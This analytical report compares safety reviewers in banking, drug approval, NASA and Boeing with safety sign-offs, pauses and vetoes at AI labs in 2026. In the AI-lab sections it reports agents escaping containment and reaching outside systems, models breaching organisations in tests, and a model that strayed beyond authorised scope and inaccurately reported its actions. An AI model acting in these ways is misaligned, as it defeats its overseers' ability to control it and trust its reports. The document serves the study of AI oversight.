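The default rate leaves out the people who were refused but would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people near the cut-off apply, and 5% of them would default if nobody checked, which is roughly the rate Berg uses. If the risk managers refuse 200 and the default rate among the other 800 falls to 2.5%, the bank has 20 defaults instead of 50. The 200 people refused would have accounted for the other 30 defaults, and the remaining 170 would have kept up their payments. Most of the refusals were therefore mistakes about the individual, but the policy was still profitable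 because the bank earned only about one percentage point a year on a loan, too little to cover the losses from a group in which 15% default within two years.

Berg also asked whether the effect came from risk managers knowing more about lending. If so, they should have helped inexperienced loan officers most, but the effect was about the same regardless of experience. In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compared risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making a candidate a saint. The devil's advocate had different incentives but no more knowledge, and Berg's point was that his presence improved behaviour even though he rarely got a candidate rejected. On that view, some of the improvement came from loan officers taking more care over what they submitted, and fewer than 30 of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted.

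A fixed cut-off also tempts people to get round it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl, in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found that loan officers entered an application several times until it passed, and that loans with more attempts defaulted more often. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* reports that low performers did more of this towards the end of the year, and that the incentives behind it reduced return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

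The bank in the study of risk managers stored every entry, so Berg could check his result using the figures that loan officers had typed in first. The estimated effect shrank only a little, from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. A lab whose rules depend on a test score is also open to manipulation, since a team could rerun the test with different settings until a model scores below the threshold. Keeping the first result where the team can't delete it would be an easy precaution.

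### Risk officers with a title

Those risk managers could refuse individual loans. Many risk officers have a more general role, and the evidence on whether they make a difference is weaker.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets. Their index combines six facts from each company's filings:

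- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

Tail risk is the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5% of days in a year, and it averaged 4.7%. Companies with a higher score on the index in 2005 and 2006 went on to have fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher went with tail risk that was 5% to 13% lower, depending on the method. For a company with the average tail risk of 4.7%, that would mean a figure between 4.1% and 4.4%.

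A cautious company may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous investments, in which case the officer does not cause the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this in their own data. The companies hurt most by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in later years, and did not strengthen them more than other companies did. The researchers also compared each company with itself over time, which removes fixed differences in caution between companies, and still found that stronger risk functions went with lower risk. They concluded that changes in appetite for risk could not fully explain this link, but conceded that the effects of risk appetite and the risk function are very hard to separate.

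The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, made a cleaner test possible. It required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that the law forced to add a committee or officer with banks that already had one, and banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. They found that neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and one method gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it.

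Risk fell at banks after the law passed, but apparently for other reasons. The finding applies only to banks near the two size limits, so it doesn't rule out an effect at the largest banks.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise several earlier studies with similar findings. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They call this "moral licensing", meaning that people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks.

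These results fit together if what matters is risk staff's power over decisions. By 2008 every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, broadly defined, so having one can't explain why some came through the crisis better. The officers' pay and rank, and how active the committee was, varied much more. This is a reason not to be much reassured when an AI lab announces a head of safety or an advisory council, until it is clear which launches they can delay.

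### Drug reviewers and the calendar

A company cannot market a new drug in the US until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. In 1992 the agency accepted fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. It promised to decide on 90% of applications within a set time, which by 2008 was ten months for most drugs and six for priority ones. According to KFF Health News, no law requires the agency to meet these deadlines, but the fees covered about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008.

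In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. They found that about 14% of these drugs later had to carry the agency's most severe warning or left the market over safety, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, also objected that it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

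Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA's records had missed many more. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so moving a few from one group to the other would noticeably change the result.

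Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found the pattern again over a longer period. They suggested that hurried reviewers cut short the last stage of review, when they settle a drug's label and how to manage its risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the errors and accounted for those explanations, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't weaken the criticism.

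Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided the argument over the FDA's official deadlines by studying when in the year and month regulators approved drugs. In the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators gave almost 19% of their approvals in December, more than double the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers wanted to finish pending work before the month or year ended or a holiday began.

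Drugs approved in these rushes later drew more reports of hospital stays, life-threatening reactions and deaths, even when the researchers compared drugs for the same disease. But doctors and patients report side effects inconsistently, and report more for popular drugs. The study also couldn't measure how many people benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, some hurry might do good.

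Time pressure appears to push reviewers towards approving. Carpenter and colleagues explain that everybody can see a missed deadline at once, whereas the harm from a bad decision appears slowly, if at all. A lab's safety team with sign-off power would face the same imbalance, so a deadline could lead to hurried approvals. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators re-examine drugs approved in a busy period before giving the final go-ahead. A lab could do something similar by releasing a model to a small group after a rushed review, then repeating the review before releasing it to everybody.

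### NASA, before and after two lost shuttles

A space launch resembles a frontier release more closely than a loan does, because both are rare and have hundreds of people working towards a date. On 27 January 1986, the night before the shuttle Challenger was due to fly, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

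The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objection. Neither did NASA's safety staff, because nobody thought to invite them to the call. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development.

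Seventeen years later, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Columbia, and hit its left wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing taken in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue their requests. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe. The board also found that the safety organisation got its funding from the shuttle programme it was supposed to check.

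The board recommended an independent technical authority to set the technical requirements and decide every request for an exception. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA created one, and later divided the role among engineering, safety and medical staff outside the programmes' chain of command.

These officials used their position in June 2006, when NASA reviewed whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overrode them. They did not take the matter further because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely that July.

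One safe flight doesn't prove Griffin was right. But the objection reached the person who made the decision, and he had to answer for overriding it. Neither had happened in 1986. The override may also have been reasonable, because the risk was mainly to an expensive vehicle.

### Boeing and the price of pilot training

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee investigated for 18 months and published its report in September 2020.

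The MAX was an update of an older plane, and Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to it without time in a flight simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required simulator training, so any safety proposal that might change what pilots had to learn could cost Boeing a lot of money. After the second crash, Boeing engineer Curtis Ewbank complained internally that managers had rejected a system called synthetic airspeed because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training. The system can reveal a faulty sensor by checking its reading against other data.

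Ewbank's complaint is one employee's account, and nobody has established that the system would have prevented either crash. The committee found other warnings. In 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and it later proved to be.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises some of Boeing's own employees to check compliance and sign off on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey obtained by a US House committee, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Key FAA officials also did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, to work at low speeds. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who holds these posts and allowed it to fine managers who interfere with them.

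### Four conditions that recur

| Reviewer | Who paid | What the reviewer knew | Rule fixed in advance | Protection from the people being checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk managers at Berg's bank | The bank, by fixed salary | The applicant's documents, but not the applicant | Rating and size of loan | A separate department with opposite incentives |
| FDA drug reviewers | Taxpayers and drug companies | The company's trial results | Approval before sale, with a target date | A government agency |
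| NASA safety staff, 1986 | NASA | Nothing about the engineers' objection | No agreed temperature limit for the seals | Little, as Marshall's head of quality reported to the hardware director |
| NASA technical authorities, 2006 | Budgets outside the programme | The same evidence as the programme | Technical requirements | A route to the administrator |
| Boeing's authorised employees | Boeing | Varied, with gaps on MCAS | Federal safety rules | Weak, judging by the 2016 survey |

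The case for a threshold fixed in advance is the strongest, because Berg measured what happened on either side of one. A threshold also means that reviewers don't have to ask to be involved. Leaving the safety staff out of the call at Marshall broke no rule, but a loan officer could not have made the loan without involving a risk manager.

There is good but less direct evidence that it helps to protect risk staff from the people they check. The bank's risk managers lost no money when they refused a loan, and Berg thinks they helped because their incentives differed from the loan officers'. This protection doesn't require isolation, since the risk managers spoke to the same loan officers repeatedly.

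How much information reviewers need is harder to judge. Reviewers at NASA and Boeing could not act on facts they never received. But the bank's risk managers did well with second-hand information, some of it from people who wanted the loan approved, so a reviewer may not need to know everything. At a lab, reviewers would probably need at least the raw test results and direct contact with the people who ran the tests.

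The case for giving safety teams a separate budget rests mainly on the Columbia board's judgement. No study here compares safety teams that have their own money with teams that don't. The FDA depends on fees from the industry it regulates, yet Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that it approves only about 60% of applications. A separate budget may matter mostly as protection, because a manager who can't fire a reviewer could otherwise cut the staff who run the tests.

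Accident inquiries are as selective as the public record of refused safety proposals because they examine only organisations that failed. They can show how a warning got lost but not how often lost warnings lead to disaster, so the banking studies deserve more weight on the size of the effect.

### From thousands of loans to a few launches

Berg's comparison at the cut-off drew on more than 6,000 loans and had a clear outcome for each, whether it defaulted within two years. If 1 frontier release in 10 caused serious harm and a sign-off halved that rate, researchers would need about 435 releases with the sign-off and 435 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A lab that made ten releases a year would take 87 years to make that many. The FDA dispute involved 314 drugs over more than a decade, and specialists still couldn't agree on whether there was an effect.

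With so few launches, a good record is also weak evidence of safety. Before Challenger, NASA had flown the shuttle 24 times without losing one. Even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 10 on every flight, NASA would have had about an 8% chance of that record. At the same odds, a lab would have a 28% chance of 12 trouble-free releases in a row. But there can be warnings before a disaster happens. Engineers had seen damaged seals on flights before the Challenger disaster and falling foam on flights before the Columbia disaster. The equivalent at a lab would be a safeguard that fails in testing, or a model that behaves badly inside the company before release.

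An AI lab also can't copy the bank's expected acceptance rate of about 80%, because it has too few releases. A bank that reviews thousands of loans can notice when a risk manager refuses half of them and ask why. If a lab's risk staff refused two or three of ten releases, they might be cautious, or that year's releases might have had more problems than usual.

Labs do make some decisions in large numbers, however. They run many A/B tests, training jobs and small updates, and could require a safety review for any that score above a preset threshold. Comparing complaints and rollbacks just above the threshold with those just below it would repeat Berg's test on a smaller scale, and would measure how well reviewers handle small, frequent problems such as flattery or a faulty filter. Labs would still have to judge whether the same people could stop a dangerous model two days before its launch,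 because a reviewer who can safely refuse a small update may still give way when the whole company is waiting.

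## Have safety sign-offs and vetoes at AI labs changed what was released?

AI labs launch too few models for anyone to repeat Berg's comparison, so the evidence comes from a handful of decisions that happened to become public. The earliest of these decisions involve the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly to review new models before release. At the time, Microsoft was building products on OpenAI's models.

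### Releases that went around the board

*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of a New Yorker investigation, describes two of three episodes from 2022 and 2023 that have come to light since OpenAI's leaders fell out. In one, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and Altman did not disclose this. In the other, Altman assured OpenAI's directors that safety panels had approved certain features of GPT-4 when they had not. The summary is second-hand, so its details deserve some caution.

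The other episode came up in court, after Elon Musk, a former investor in OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury heard a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her wider complaint that Altman told different people opposite things.

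Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the larger claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness on nonprofit boards said a board could not accept such conduct, but the expert was assuming that Molo would prove his facts. Murati's answer does not establish that the review was skipped, because an executive who catches a false statement about a review can still insist on holding it. She and Musk both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, although she was testifying under oath.

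The trouble in these episodes was over whether a review was required or had already happened. In none of them did the board examine a product and refuse it, or an executive openly override a refusal. A sign-off does little if staff have to take an executive's word that the reviewers gave it or weren't needed. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by letting the Safety Advisory Group decide whether the rules apply in doubtful cases. Confirming that the reviewers signed off requires something like Control Room, where the software looks up the approval itself. A lab could build its release system the same way, so that nobody could publish a model until the reviewers had entered their decision.

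In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Staff pushed back, and he returned within days. The directors did not cite a skipped safety review as their reason, so the dispute was not simply between safety and sales. Still, after the board's decision was reversed, safety reviewers at OpenAI had little reason to think that their own refusal to sign off on a release would be upheld.

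### OpenAI's two pauses

In July and September 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and reached outside systems. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

OpenAI says that after the July incident it immediately stopped its frontier models from working on any run in its research clusters that could execute code. On 7 August it said it was slowing work on Astra because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra had no part in the July incident and that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations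 continued.

OpenAI gave more than one reason for its new safeguards and training pause. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. It also said that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Fortune notes that the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. But in September Fortune (2026) reported that the company had described the training pause as a response to the incident.

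The rule and the incident probably caused different parts of the hold. A rule about one model reaching a threshold can explain why OpenAI slowed Astra, which had not misbehaved in July, but it cannot easily explain why the company halted code-running jobs across its research clusters straight after the incident. The incident may also have made OpenAI readier to rate Astra Critical, because people who have just watched a model break into another company are likely to take a high score on a hacking test more seriously.

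It is not clear whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause. The Next Web reports that Pachocki and Brockman, two of the company's most senior executives, announced the pause on social media. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it restarted its largest run on 28 August.

Astra reached its first customers on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI had said it was slowing the model down. OpenAI hadn't previously announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. The company limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold therefore seems to have changed the timing of Astra's release, who got full access and what protections were in place. It did not keep the model off the market, but OpenAI had written the rule only to set conditions for release.

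The second pause, in September, covered training of the company's most powerful models. The Insider reports that OpenAI's own monitoring system caught the incident that led to it, whereas in July the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI doesn't seem to have publicised the end of the pause as widely as the beginning. According to Infocom, TechCrunch was still asking the company at the end of November whether it was over.

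OpenAI has not said how much research it lost to either pause. In early September it said that its AI agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. If so, agents accounted for at least three-quarters of the total, and halting all their work would have stopped that share of the company's research. The actual loss was smaller, since neither pause stopped everything and a company may overrate the output of its own agents. The more research a lab hands to its models, the more it will lose with each day of a pause, and the harder it will be for a safety team to ask for one.

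### A launch that OpenAI called off

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope users had authorised. The tests also raised concerns about how accurately it reported what it had done.

The scientists who commented in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the halt. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and thought it odd that anyone would debate whether to sell it. He pointed out that the published information did not indicate how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, wanted a way to find out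 how companies make such decisions, and said the decisions shouldn't depend solely on a voluntary process.

Of all the holds in 2026, this one looks most like a launch check working as intended, because the company had a launch date, the tests went badly, and it did not release the model. The hold may also be a result of the GPT-4o update. The Preparedness Framework does not track whether a model stays within authorised limits, so a fault of this kind would fit better under OpenAI's 2025 promise, made after that update, to block launches over a model's behaviour. That is a guess, since OpenAI has not described how it reached the decision.

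Circumstances also favored shelving the model. OpenAI had just stopped training its most capable systems after a second incident in three months, and its chief executive had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. A tester who reported the same results in a quiet month, with a competitor about to launch, might have had a harder time getting the model shelved. Nobody would have had to block the model if the leadership agreed with the test results.

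There is less evidence about Meta. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was also implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had an interest in showing that companies can restrain themselves.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back a finished model for longer than OpenAI did. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had kept Mythos from release between February and June 2026, and that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise scathing about Anthropic, quotes the remark. If Amodei is right, Anthropic gave up a considerable part of its lead several months before the incidents of the summer.

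Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reports that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails made such a pause unnecessary. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, for several weeks. This was narrower than OpenAI's pause, but if those weeks had begun by mid-August, Anthropic was already holding back some of its own training when it said it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's.

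Anthropic's next delay affected pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it decided the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei says no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had written that the speed of progress since the summer was one of two things that convinced him to slow down.

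Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also diverted dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests the extra time was useful.

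Tech Trenches doubts that the pause matters much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, so the company's own documents are the only source for the plan and the delay. Meanwhile, Anthropic released new models in September and on 9 November, shortly before it listed its shares. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay became news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless.

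The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was real. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, as the post acknowledges. The prospectus presented the delay as a business risk.

No pledge required Anthropic to delay. In February it had dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's leaders chose to wait and could also choose to stop waiting, so the delay is little evidence of what would happen if an employee wanted to wait and they didn't.

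| What the company held back | For how long | Reason it gave | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training, summer 2026 | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | The July incident; new safeguards | "Great cost and delays", without a figure |
| OpenAI: Astra | 27 days after the company announced the slowdown | Critical cyber capability | Unknown, as there was no earlier release date |
| OpenAI: training, autumn 2026 | 11 days at most | The September incident | Harm to its competitive position, without a figure |
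| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the October release | Poor results in internal tests | Not stated |
| Meta: a Muse model | Not stated | Safety and security concerns | Not stated |
| Anthropic: Mythos | February to June 2026 | Consistent with its mission, in Amodei's view | Part of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic: pretraining | At least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment | More than 100 staff moved, and part of its lead |

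In every row, the company itself is the main source on who decided and why. Incidents best explain OpenAI's two training pauses, a written threshold best explains the hold on Astra, and test results best explain the GPT-6.1 decision. Anthropic's pretraining delay looks like a voluntary decision by its leaders.

### What happened to the people who did the checking

During the same months, OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team and dismissed three safety researchers. The company and its critics disagree about what these events meant.

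The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that there is no dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

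Having someone look at all the risks together matters more than whether the team still exists. Constantin thinks no single team now does this. Suppose a new model is fairly good at finding flaws in software and fairly good at hiding its actions from monitoring systems. The person responsible for cyberattack risks and the person responsible for self-improving AI might each conclude that the model falls below their threshold, although the two skills together are more dangerous than either alone. The head of safety, whom both report to, could still put the two findings together. Specialists who work closer to the people building the model may also hear about problems sooner. No outsider has the evidence to say whether OpenAI's reviews got better or worse.

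The dismissals are harder to assess. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the July incident. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, evaluated whether models were aligned. None of them is known to have had authority to sign off on releases, but they produced the kind of evidence that someone with that authority needs.

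In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that OpenAI was still drawing up its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. Before it did, she accidentally opened a sensitive message, and she told the executive within minutes.

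OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. Financial Express reprints the statement, along with Wang's allegation that she and her colleagues were not the first employees OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances.

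The main disagreement is over the rules at the time, which the researchers say were changing and OpenAI says were clear. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders cannot compare the rules with what the three did. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, including people who work on safety. But the letter made a narrower complaint that could be right even if OpenAI was justified in all three cases. Colleagues who do not know which act led to a dismissal will avoid many acts that might have, such as sending a worrying test result to an outside evaluator.

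OpenAI could fix much of this without discussing individuals by publishing rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, as the researchers asked it to do. They addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as responsible for overseeing safety. The public answer came from the research leaders. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) presents it as a response to the researchers' claim that staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

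Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that outsiders still depend on each lab's own choice of what to disclose when something goes wrong, and that the dismissals make this plain.

### Evaluators inside the building

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on the 12th. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or give outside assessors much less access.

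OpenAI went ahead with the plan. In its October reply it said it was finalising contracts, and in November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. The fear about access was more justified, at least according to Zvi, who thinks the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Amodei wrote at the end of November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

None of these arrangements gives the evaluators a veto, but evaluators can check claims that outsiders currently have to take on trust. Anthropic, for instance, says that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety research. An evaluator who can read the job logs could test that objection quickly.

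An evaluator could also find out whether a pause started and ended when the company said it did, and whether anyone had asked for it earlier. That would make it riskier for the company to publish an inaccurate account, but it would not give a worried employee more power over a launch. Amodei's proposed law would leave the power to block releases with regulators and give evaluators a role closer to that of bank supervisors.

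### Has a safety body ever stopped a launch?

No safety body at a leading lab is publicly known to have blocked a release that the leadership still wanted. OpenAI's well-being advisers came close when they opposed adult mode, but the company first went ahead against their advice and shelved the feature after investors had also objected.

On paper, the strongest safety check on releases is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases" until the company had put certain protections in place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, left the committee in 2024, which observers saw as making it more independent. The other three members also sit on OpenAI's board. Under an agreement with California's attorney general over the company's restructuring, Kolter may attend every meeting of the for-profit company's board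 as an observer. No case has become public in which the committee requested a delay that executives opposed.

The lack of publicly known refusals is weak evidence either way. If a lab's safety body reviews 30 releases and has a 10% chance of refusing each one, the chance that it refuses none is only about 4%. But if outsiders hear about only three in ten refusals, the chance that they hear of none is about 40%. A refusal that the company upholds may be especially likely to stay secret, because the company doesn't have to explain why it withheld a product it hadn't announced.

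A veto that really does go unused could have two explanations. Leaders may avoid proposing launches they know the reviewers would refuse, in which case the veto works without anyone seeing it. Or the reviewers may never refuse a launch because they know leaders would ignore them. For example, two hypothetical labs each plan 30 launches, 3 of them unsafe. At the first lab, leaders anticipate the veto and drop the 3 unsafe launches, and the reviewers approve the other 27. At the second, the veto has no force, and the reviewers approve all 30. Both labs can truthfully say that their safety team has never blocked a launch.

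OpenAI's handling of Astra fits fairly well with the idea that labs act in anticipation of a safety review. The company slowed the model on 7 August, when it was saying only that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, and it had safeguards ready by launch. GPT-6.1 may fit too, if executives dropped the model because they expected the launch review to refuse it. But they could have had plenty of other reasons that month, including fear of another incident.

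The Deployment Safety Board's history suggests the opposite, as do Anthropic's decision to drop its promise before it had to keep it and the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Altman. If people could launch without completing a review, or could be wrongly told that they didn't need one, they had little reason to expect a veto.

The incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, so they don't show whether sign-offs and vetoes have changed what was released. A veto over releases could not have prevented them, even if everyone had respected it. OpenAI has since required an approved safety case before research jobs that use agents, which adds a sign-off at the stage where the failures occurred.

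Staff as a group may have had more influence than any safety body. In 2023 their objections helped bring back a chief executive whom the board had removed. In 2026, according to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for a slower pace. The petition may only have asked for what executives already wanted. If it did change their minds, the dismissals a few weeks later matter more than they appear to in the formal record, because they could leave fewer people willing to sign the next petition even if the company kept every written power in place.

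To tell whether executives anticipate reviewers' objections or reviewers are simply weak, someone would have to find a launch that leaders badly wanted and reviewers opposed, at a time when no recent incident had given leaders another reason for caution. A lab's drafts of abandoned launch plans would show whether executives had changed course to suit the reviewers. Apollo is due to publish two reports on OpenAI, and it would be useful for one of them to include a count of those drafts.
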